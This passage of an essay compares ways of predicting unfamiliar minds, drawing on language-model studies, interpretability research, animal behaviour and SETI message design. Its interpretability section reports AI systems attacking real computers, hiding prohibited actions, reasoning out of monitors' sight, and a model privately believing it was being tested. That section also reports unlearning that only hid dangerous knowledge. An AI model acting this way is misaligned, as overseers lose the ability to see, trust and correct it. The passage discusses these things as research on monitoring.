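0.25 × *u*(3,000) > 0.2 × *u*(4,000)

which is the opposite of the second preference. Someone who assumed that people were consistent in this way would be wrong about the majority on one of the two questions, whatever value people placed on money.

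Language models make this kind of error about people. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large collection of human choices between gambles. The models' predictions of what people would choose were closer to the option with the highest average payoff than people's real choices were. People also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their actions, and the models' interpretations closely matched people's. Perhaps the models learned more about how people explain one another's behavior than about how people behave.

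An interpreter who follows the principle of charity makes a similar assumption deliberately. The assumption is a sensible starting point for understanding an unknown alien, since a species that builds transmitters must get many things right. It is less useful for predicting which mistakes the alien will make.

### Extrapolating from past behaviour

A predictor can also expect a creature to keep behaving as it has before, without assuming anything about its rationality. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, and the parent then brings up food. Anyone who had watched a thousand nests could predict the pecks very well. But when Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck offered chicks a series of models in the late 1940s, a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a lifelike gull's head.

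The hypotheses "chicks peck at their parents" and "chicks peck at thin red things with sharp contrasts" predict the same behaviour at the nest. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so watching another thousand nests would not have shown which was right. Benson-Tilsen makes this point about unfamiliar minds in general. Observers who know only the surface pattern of a mind's behaviour can rely on it while conditions stay the same, but a mind that keeps learning will often meet new conditions.

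Predictors also have to decide which past behaviour is relevant. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this decision. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of test.

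For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes followed consistent patterns. A statistical model trained on the judgements predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds 46 per cent of the time and a right answer 32 per cent. For example, people who saw an AI model fail an easy question about colours were likely to doubt that it could answer a hard one about chemistry, but they learned little from seeing it get the easy question right.

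These patterns are reasonable for human students, but they misled people about Llama-2, a language model released in 2023. It correctly worked out a figure in economics but failed at simple arithmetic. It tracked which positions three football players had swapped, then got an almost identical question wrong. It correctly identified sympathy as the basis of morality for the philosopher Hume, but could not identify which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games as a punishment. Today's models answer such questions easily, but the example shows that another kind of mind may succeed at one task and fail at a second, even when people who can do the first can usually do both.

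Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models, on a scale from 0 to 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and the weakest model scored 0.466. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might if mistakes did serious harm, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the same weak model scored best, at 0.392. The second difference is small, and the expectations came from the statistical model, not directly from people. But the result suggests that a more capable system can be harder to rely on safely, because its successes make people overconfident.

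Suppose one system can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. People who see the second system solve an advanced problem will probably trust it with elementary calculus too. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong. If they give the first system only arithmetic, it will get everything right, even though it is the less capable of the two.

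According to He and colleagues, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found in 2024 that people judge what should be hard for a language model by what is hard for humans. People who extrapolate from another mind's behaviour may therefore still rely on self-simulation.

### Looking at the mechanism

Someone who examines how a mind works can find out which of two rules it follows rather than guess from its outputs. Doing so requires access to the mind's parts, so the best evidence comes from artificial networks. Researchers have fully described how some small networks add numbers, but much larger networks are harder to describe.

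According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and explaining how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks.

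Lindsey gives two main reasons for the change. Developers increasingly need to explain bad behaviour, including cases where AI systems attacked real computers or tried to hide prohibited actions. Reading what a model writes may also become less informative, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model.

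One new method translates a network's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have contained the right information.

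However, the training doesn't directly require the words to have their ordinary meanings. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which a sentence about the weather stood for something else, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked important findings with other methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey argues that as models write down less of their reasoning, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects their internal activity.

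Researchers have also returned to studying individual artificial neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords but usually worse than using programs trained on labelled examples. They also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about computer security. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who judged the models only by their answers could easily have concluded that it was gone.

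Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic about how far inspection can go. Early researchers found a neuron in an image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and many took such cases as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata instead blames the design of that early network and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, the share of neurons in the last layer that people could easily interpret rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent. Cammarata calls this account a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, predicting what billions of neurons will do together requires more than knowing what each one responds to.

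An English description also has to use the nearest familiar terms for any distinction that no human has drawn, and the reader might not notice what is missing.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on how the other mind differs from the predictor's:

| How the other mind differs | Most suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| It has different information but a similar architecture | Self-simulation | The predictor forgets to set aside what only they know |
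| It has a different architecture but is good at getting what it wants | Rational prediction | The predictor is wrong about what it wants |
| It makes systematic mistakes in familiar conditions | Extrapolation from behaviour | The conditions change |
| It makes systematic mistakes in new conditions | Inspection of the mechanism | The predictor can't interpret what is inside |

With a distant alien, we would not know which row applied, and we could not inspect its mechanism. Self-simulation would be the easiest method to use but the hardest to check. Rational prediction would be safer for matters affecting the alien's survival or the success of its engineering, where serious mistakes would have done it harm. If it answered several messages, we could begin to extrapolate from its behaviour, but we would still have to guess which of our messages it considered similar.

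The methods are most informative when their predictions differ. Suppose we send an alien a list of primes with one obvious mistake. A person in its place might politely ignore the mistake, while an agent that wanted only to establish an accurate exchange would correct it. One reply would not settle how the alien thinks, but it would give us some reason to prefer one method next time.

### Telling wants from mistakes

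Even unlimited observation of an agent's behaviour cannot alone reveal what the agent values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent in two parts. A *reward function* gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation, and a *planner* turns those values into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner always picks the most valuable option, and other planners make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

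Imagine a creature that finds two boxes in front of it every morning and always picks the left one. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of left box | Value of right box | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It likes the left box | 1 | 0 | Takes the box with the higher value |
| It dislikes the left box and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the box with the lower value |
| It follows a habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the left box whatever the values are |

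We learn more about what the creature does from each new experiment, but an explanation of each type always remains. Suppose the left box has always contained food, and when we move the food to the right box, the creature starts to pick that one. This rules out a simple habit of going left. But the creature may like food, or it may dislike food and choose badly, or it may have a habit of going wherever the food is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation of its behaviour could not help.

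Simplicity hardly favours "it likes the box and chooses well" over "it dislikes the box and chooses badly". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity, as Solomonoff did, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A programmer can turn the first explanation into the second by reversing the sign of the values and of the rule for choosing, which adds very little to the program. The habit explanation is also short, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

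They also argue that the explanation we would accept for a real person is longer than any of these, because it has to describe the person's actual biases. They do not prove this, since nobody has precisely defined the explanation we would accept. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, and as with universal priors, there is no agreed test of which languages are reasonable.

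Yet people constantly distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that do not come from observation alone. One might be that someone who touches a hot stove and screams did not want to be burned. An alien that started from different assumptions might watch people buy cigarettes, try to quit and then buy more, and conclude that they enjoy failing to quit.

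This matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the creature or trade with it, but little to someone who only wants to predict which box it will pick, because all the explanations predict the same choice. Suppose the box it wants is worth 1 point to it and the other is worth −1. Whichever box a helper chooses, the creature may end up 2 points worse off than it would have been with the other. Choosing by coin toss reduces that loss to 1 point on average, whichever box the creature wants, and the helper can't guarantee a smaller average loss.

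Looking inside the creature might help with part of the problem. If no part of it ever compared the two boxes, the habit explanation would be much more plausible. But suppose we found a part that gave each box a number and another that picked the box with the higher number. We could interpret the number as how much the creature likes a box and conclude that it chooses well, or as how much it dislikes a box and conclude that it chooses badly. To decide between these interpretations, we would need to know how the creature used the number elsewhere, and we would still have to assume something about what makes a number count as liking.

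### Forecasts that the agent hears

A different limit applies even to a predictor who knows everything about an agent. Suppose the agent must press a left or a right button, and it always listens to the predictor's forecast and then does the opposite. No forecast the predictor announces can be correct. The argument resembles Putnam's construction of a string of digits that defeats any given method of prediction, since each digit there depends on the prediction just made.

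The limit applies to announcing a forecast to the agent. The predictor may still know in advance that the agent will press the right button after hearing "left", and can write this in a sealed envelope. For the limit to apply, the agent must also hear and understand the forecast and be free to act on it. A forecast sent to a planet a hundred light years away could not affect what the aliens there do this year.

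Announced forecasts can be correct when agents respond less sharply. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, examined predictions that change what people do. Suppose that a poll announces that a fraction *p* of voters will support a candidate, and that some voters then switch to the other side because the candidate seems to be winning too easily. If the candidate's actual support is

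0.9 − 0.5 × *p*

then an announcement of 80 per cent leads to support of 50 per cent and is wrong. But an announcement of 60 per cent leads to support of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so it is right. If support changes smoothly with the announcement, without any sudden jumps, at least one announcement will always be correct.

The contrary agent has no such point, because it jumps from one button to the other. It would have one if it were less decisive. For example, if it pressed the left button half the time after hearing "the chance of left is 50 per cent", that forecast would be correct.

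Two minds that predict each other can run into the same problem even if neither announces anything. Suppose a human and an alien each secretly choose one of two buttons. The human wins if their choices match, and the alien wins if they differ. If each could predict the other perfectly and acted on the prediction, the choices would always both match and differ, which is impossible. So at least one must sometimes predict wrongly, even if their minds are identical. Either can protect itself by choosing at random, because the other will then lose about half the time despite knowing the exact odds.

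## Searches, messages and strategies that rely on shared reasoning

Nobody can examine an alien's inner workings or look up its past behaviour, so people who search for aliens, send them messages or worry about them have mostly asked what they themselves would do in the aliens' place.

### Canals and Morse code from Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of lines on Mars and called them channels. Translators rendered the word as "canals", which suggests that somebody dug them. *Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski, 2025) recounts how the American astronomer Percival Lowell took the lines for a vast irrigation system, mapped them and published three books about them. Other observers also saw the lines, including the well-known astronomer William Pickering. Space probes showed conclusively in the 1960s that the canals were an illusion.

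Even if the lines had been real, Lowell would still have had to infer that they were for irrigation. He lived in an age of great canals (the Suez Canal opened in 1869), and he credited the Martians with a project that his contemporaries might have undertaken on a drying planet.

According to Djorgovski, Guglielmo Marconi, Nikola Tesla and Thomas Edison all thought they had detected radio signals from Mars, and Marconi thought the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. To do that, the Martians would have had to learn a telegraph code invented on Earth. M in Morse is also only two dashes, which stray radio noise could easily produce. The three men were listening at frequencies of a few kilohertz, and radio waves at those frequencies cannot pass through the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere that none of them knew about.

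The way people expect aliens to send signals has changed along with human technology. *Counting on Beauty* traces the change from light signals to radio and then to laser pulses. This is a reason to be modest about such expectations, but it doesn't show that radio searches are a mistake, since astronomers can search only with the instruments they have.

### Meeting at the hydrogen line

Cocconi and Morrison reasoned that senders hoping to find a young civilisation would make their signal easy for it to detect, so they would avoid frequencies that planetary atmospheres absorb. That left radio waves between about 1 and 10,000 megahertz (MHz), too wide a range to search easily for a weak signal in 1959. But hydrogen gas in space emits at 1,420 MHz, a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Cocconi and Morrison argued that every observer in the universe must know this frequency, and that radio astronomers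 would build sensitive receivers for it early on.

The economist Thomas Schelling used their proposal in 1960 as an example of a *focal point*, a choice that parties unable to communicate both make because each expects the other to make it. In his best-known example, people must find each other in New York without arranging a time or place. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, reports that an American television programme tried this in 2006. The players met within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square. They succeeded because they all knew the city's landmarks and thought of noon as a special time. Wright warns that we can be sure of sharing very little with aliens.

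For the hydrogen line to work, the listeners must assume that the senders:

- want a younger civilisation to find them, and consider the Sun a likely place for one
- will repeat a message for years without an answer
- use radio, and consider hydrogen's frequency special
- expect the listeners to consider it special too.

The senders must assume that the listeners:

- have radio receivers and know about the hydrogen line
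- are searching for artificial signals, and will look in the right direction at the right time
- have asked themselves which frequency a sender would choose
- will recognise the signal as artificial.

Civilizations that know the same physics may still choose different frequencies. Hydrogen clouds make the galaxy noisy at 1,420 MHz, so a sensible sender might avoid that exact frequency. Some astronomers prefer the band between the hydrogen line and the hydroxyl line at 1,667 MHz. Another suggestion is to multiply the hydrogen line's wavelength by π, which gives a frequency of about 452 MHz. If each side independently has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the hydrogen line, both will choose it only 9 per cent of the time.

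Wright explored an alternative based on the physicist Max Planck's "natural" units, which Planck expected to keep their meaning for extraterrestrial cultures. The Planck frequency is far too high to use, so Wright multiplied it repeatedly by the fine-structure constant, a pure number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Thirteen multiplications give orange light, and fifteen give microwaves. But Wright points out that the method depends on human choices. Physicists could equally define the units with a version of Planck's constant that is 2π times larger, or start from the quark's charge, which is a third of the electron's. Because the fine-structure constant depends on the square of the charge, the multiplier would then be about 1/1,233.

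Modern telescopes can search billions of frequencies at once, so less now depends on guessing the frequency, but sender and receiver still have to coordinate in direction and time. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reviews proposals to time signals by supernovae and other conspicuous events. It also considers pulsars, whose regular pulses could serve as a shared clock but don't single out any moment for signaling. *A Dual-Burst Geometrical Prescription for Concurrent Signaling* (2026) uses pairs of cosmic explosions, such as gamma-ray bursts, to work out where and when to look, though sender and receiver must still choose the same pair.

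### A language that begins with dots

In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for talking to beings who know no human language and to whom we can show nothing. In *Towards a Cosmic Language*, Freudenthal (1980) openly states his main assumption that the receivers have minds similar to ours, whatever their bodies are like.

Freudenthal's Lincos starts with arithmetic. He first considers sending four dots, the unknown word POF, two dots, the unknown word RIK, and six dots. This could mean 4 + 2 = 6, but it could also mean that 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6, with POF as "equals" and RIK as "subtracted from". He therefore introduces one new word at a time, beginning with messages such as "4 RIK 4". Even in these, RIK could mean "divides exactly" as well as "equals". The receiver has to trust that the sender would have included "2 RIK 4" if RIK meant "divides".

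Freudenthal introduces variables by following equations such as 3 + 7 = 7 + 3 and 3 + 11 = 11 + 3 with 3 + A = A + 3. He introduces time with dashes of different lengths, each with a number proportional to its length. He explains behaviour through a sort of radio play whose characters discuss mathematics.

Bassi, in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, describes a scene in which one character asks another to solve 4*x* = 10. The questioner replies *Mal* to the answers 10/4 and 1/4, and *Ben* to 5/2. The answer 10/4 is correct but not simplified, so *Mal* must mean "bad" rather than "false". A receiver has to realise that an answer can be true and still unwelcome, and that the speakers are characters in a play. Bassi concludes that the receivers' language must handle context and implication in essentially the same way as ours.

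A particular human philosophy may also have influenced the design of Lincos. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) argues that intuitionism, the view of Freudenthal's mentor Brouwer, played a pivotal role.

### Pictures for unknown eyes

Other designers have relied on pictures. The plaque launched on Pioneer 10 in 1972 shows a man with one hand raised, a woman, the spacecraft, the planets and a map of pulsars. It uses a property of hydrogen as the unit of measurement. *The Pioneer Plaque* (Rosenthal, 2016) presents it as an attempt to use science as a universal language. But the art historian Ernst Gombrich objected that the arrow marking the spacecraft's path would mean nothing to beings whose ancestors never had bows and arrows.

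The designer Edward Tufte proposed a replacement for the Pioneer plaque that featured a levitation trick. In *Pioneer space plaque and redesign*, a reader named Russ wondered whether the trick might look like ordinary life on a planet with little gravity. Tufte replied that people who plan such messages usually expect aliens to be far more advanced than we are, and so able to work out any reasonable scientific message. This is the argument from superior intelligence again, and it is weak here because no one can work out what an arrow or a raised hand means by intelligence alone.

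In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message of 1,679 binary digits towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. In *40 Years Ago, Earth Beamed Its First Postcard to the Stars* (2014), the journalist Nadia Drake describes how her father, the astronomer Frank Drake, designed it. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, the receivers should think of arranging the digits in a 23 by 73 grid. They will then see pictures of DNA, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope. Beside the human is the number 14, which gives a person's height in units of the signal's wavelength, 12.6 centimetres, or 1.76 metres in total.

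*SETI in vivo* (2017) points out that the receivers could arrange the digits in a spiral or in three dimensions instead of a flat grid. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) describes a measure of structure that a computer can use to pick out the correct grid without any information about familiar shapes. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) also recovers the layout by algorithm, and warns that the receivers may not have vision like ours. But the receivers could find the right grid without knowing that the figure is a body or that the number beside it is a height.

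### Tests on human readers

Before the Arecibo message, Frank Drake tested a 551-digit picture on the people who had attended a 1961 meeting about the search for aliens. According to Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth’s First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*, only the engineer Bernard Oliver decoded it. He replied with a coded picture of a martini glass containing an olive. Drake later tested the Arecibo message on Carl Sagan, who quickly understood almost everything except the chemistry. Biochemists understood that part almost immediately.

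*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a test of a message made of symbols instead of pictures. Michael Busch wrote it, and Rachel Reddick deciphered it in about twelve hours, mostly with pencil and paper. She noticed that two strings of digits were unusually common and occurred almost equally often, and correctly took them for opening and closing brackets. From there she worked out equality, whole numbers and arithmetic. The step from mathematics to physics was hardest. She got through the chemistry faster by recognising the formulas for hydrogen, oxygen and water, and she already knew what the Sun is made of. Busch and Reddick also gave the message to five students for up to an hour each. Three identified the brackets, and two of those also found the sign for equality.

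*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes a larger test, in which Heller posted nearly two million digits on social media in 2016. The digits encoded seven pages of numbers and pictures. Of the 305 replies, 66 contained the correct solution, and about half of those came from people who worked entirely independently. Heller had defined the units with the larger version of Planck's constant, so some solvers found that their figures differed from the usual ones by a factor of about 2.5. They could still recover the right scale from the signal's wavelength, which suggests that a well-designed message can be understood despite a difference in convention. But Heller had also posted six questions, so readers knew to look for such things as the aliens' height and lifespan. Most of the successful solvers lived in western Europe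 or on the east coast of North America, and none lived in Africa, China or India, perhaps because the challenge was in English.

In 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a mock alien message as part of an art project. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that a community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw signal in ten days. A father and daughter took about a year to decode it into a picture of five amino acids. The participants then could not agree on what the amino acids represented, according to the television station KVIA.

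The writers and readers in all these tests belonged to the same species, and most had learned much the same science. If human readers cannot understand a message, aliens probably won't either, but success with human readers is much weaker evidence that aliens would understand it. Even the human readers recovered the structure of messages more easily than their meaning.

### Only the radio builders

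Senders can still use the defence in *Counting on Beauty* that only aliens who build transmitters matter, and that these aliens will think enough like us. In 1968 the mathematician Solomon Golomb argued that radio depends on culture, because no individual can invent it from nothing and its builders must accumulate knowledge over many generations. He concluded that they must understand that information keeps its meaning when somebody else repeats it, which would give them some common ground with human language.

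Golomb's argument makes it very likely that anyone who could answer us has some form of teaching. But a focal point also requires both sides to find the same things obvious, and a working transmitter does not show what its builders find obvious. *Counting on Beauty* itself discusses the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's claim that scientific traditions can differ so much that they share no standard for settling disputes. Even "mass" means different things in Newton's physics and Einstein's. However, engineers can agree on how an antenna behaves while disagreeing about the theory behind it.

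The restriction also leaves out aliens who have abandoned radio or never wanted to use it to contact anyone. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Extraterrestrial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical civilisation that signals with beams of neutrinos, which are very hard to detect, and has to wait a century or two for us to build a receiver. Djorgovski thinks aliens are highly unlikely to announce themselves with twentieth-century technology in a way that we can understand, but still values the searches. Looking for the only aliens we could find is reasonable, as long as nobody assumes they are typical.

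### Silence out of fear

Strategy depends on what aliens want as well as on how they think. The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every civilisation wants above all to survive.
2. Civilisations grow, but the universe's resources are limited.
3. Two distant civilisations can't be sure of each other's intentions, and the weaker one may quickly become the stronger.
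4. So it is safest to hide, and to destroy any civilisation that reveals itself.

Our fear of aliens may reflect human behaviour more than theirs. Djorgovski describes stories of alien invasion, from H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* onwards, as projections of human wars of conquest, colonialism and slavery. Hopes about aliens can also be projections. *Counting on Beauty* predicts that long-lived civilisations will be moral, because those with superior technology and inferior morals will destroy themselves. But a species could be peaceful at home and still be ruthless towards strangers.

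The dark forest argument also depends on what each side believes about the other. Suppose that a civilisation would lose 1,000 points if it were attacked, and 20 if it struck first, including the risk of giving away its position, but that striking first would remove the danger completely. Striking first is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will attack is above 20/1,000, or 2 per cent. If all civilisations put that chance at 1 per cent, none will strike. But if the same species, with the same weapons, each put it at 5 per cent because they expect the others to be afraid, all of them will strike and confirm one another's fears.

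The argument needs much weaker premises to justify staying quiet than to predict that aliens in general will hide or attack. One dangerous listener might be enough to make a message a mistake, even if a thousand others were friendly. The prediction requires nearly all aliens to share the same fears and to have a reliable weapon that takes few resources.

### Expecting another mind to match one's own

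The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined two players facing a single prisoner's dilemma with no way to communicate. If both are perfectly rational and know it, he argued, they will reach the same answer, so either both will cooperate or both will defect (refuse to cooperate). He concluded that each should cooperate, and called this way of thinking *superrationality*.

The payoffs to "you" in such a game might be:

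| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose that the other player will match your choice with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. Your average payoffs are then

cooperating: 3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*

defecting: 1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, or when *p* is above 5/7 (about 0.71). If *p* is 0.8, cooperating brings 2.4 on average and defecting brings 1.8. If *p* is 0.6, cooperating brings 1.8 and defecting brings 2.6.

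*Causal decision theorists*, who judge a choice only by what it causes, object that this calculation treats evidence about the other player's choice as if it influenced that choice. Your decision cannot affect what the other player does if you have no contact. If the other player will cooperate with probability *q* regardless of what you do, cooperating brings 3*q* and defecting brings 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 1. Defecting is therefore better by *q* + 1, whatever *q* is. The objection seems especially natural when the other player is an alien a hundred light years away, which may have made its choice before you were born.

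Hofstadter's defenders can reply that two players who follow the causal argument get 1 each, while two who follow Hofstadter's argument get 3 each. This reply has some force if the players are exact copies of the same mind, though philosophers still disagree about it. For aliens, the more immediate problem is that nobody has good evidence that *p* is above 0.71.

It was not that high even among Hofstadter's friends. In 1983 he invited 20 of them to play this game, and each made a single choice that counted against all 19 others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each cooperator matched only 5 of the other 19 players and earned 15 points, while each defector earned 43. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned 57.

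Superrationality and the dark forest argument both start from the idea that aliens think as we do, but they lead to opposite policies. If an alien's choice matched ours, as superrationality assumes, we could expect peace by choosing peace. In the dark forest argument, each side expects the other to share its fears but does not treat its own restraint as evidence that the other will hold back.

### What the silence is evidence about

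No one has yet confirmed a signal from aliens. We can't yet learn anything about aliens from the Arecibo message, because a reply from M13 could not arrive for about 50,000 years. Searches of nearby stars are more informative, but mainly about aliens who send strong signals to us in forms that astronomers have looked for.

Before a search for a beacon on the hydrogen line, four possibilities might each have a probability of 25 per cent: there are no technological civilisations nearby, there are some that think very differently from us, there are some that think as we do but keep quiet, or one that thinks as we do is transmitting such a beacon. If the search would detect a beacon 80 per cent of the time, and silence is certain in the other three cases, then finding nothing lowers the probability of a beacon from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent and raises each of the others to about 31 per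 cent. The total for aliens who think as we do, whether quiet or transmitting, falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent, so the silence is mild evidence against them. But it does not change the odds between aliens who think differently and like-minded aliens who keep quiet.

Even if every alien reasoned exactly like a human radio astronomer, a silent sky would be unsurprising, because they might all listen much more than they transmit. Astronomers on Earth have spent decades listening. According to Scientific American, there have been at least two dozen deliberate transmissions from Earth since 1974, many of them brief.

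Other explanations depend on minds unlike ours. Djorgovski suggests that we may be as unable to recognise advanced technology as primates watching a passenger jet. He also suggests that advanced civilisations may have no interest in spreading across the galaxy the way European empires spread across the Earth.

A beacon at 1,420 MHz would be evidence that at least one other species had made the same guess as Cocconi and Morrison. But it would not show how common such species are, because a search at that frequency would miss any that guessed differently.
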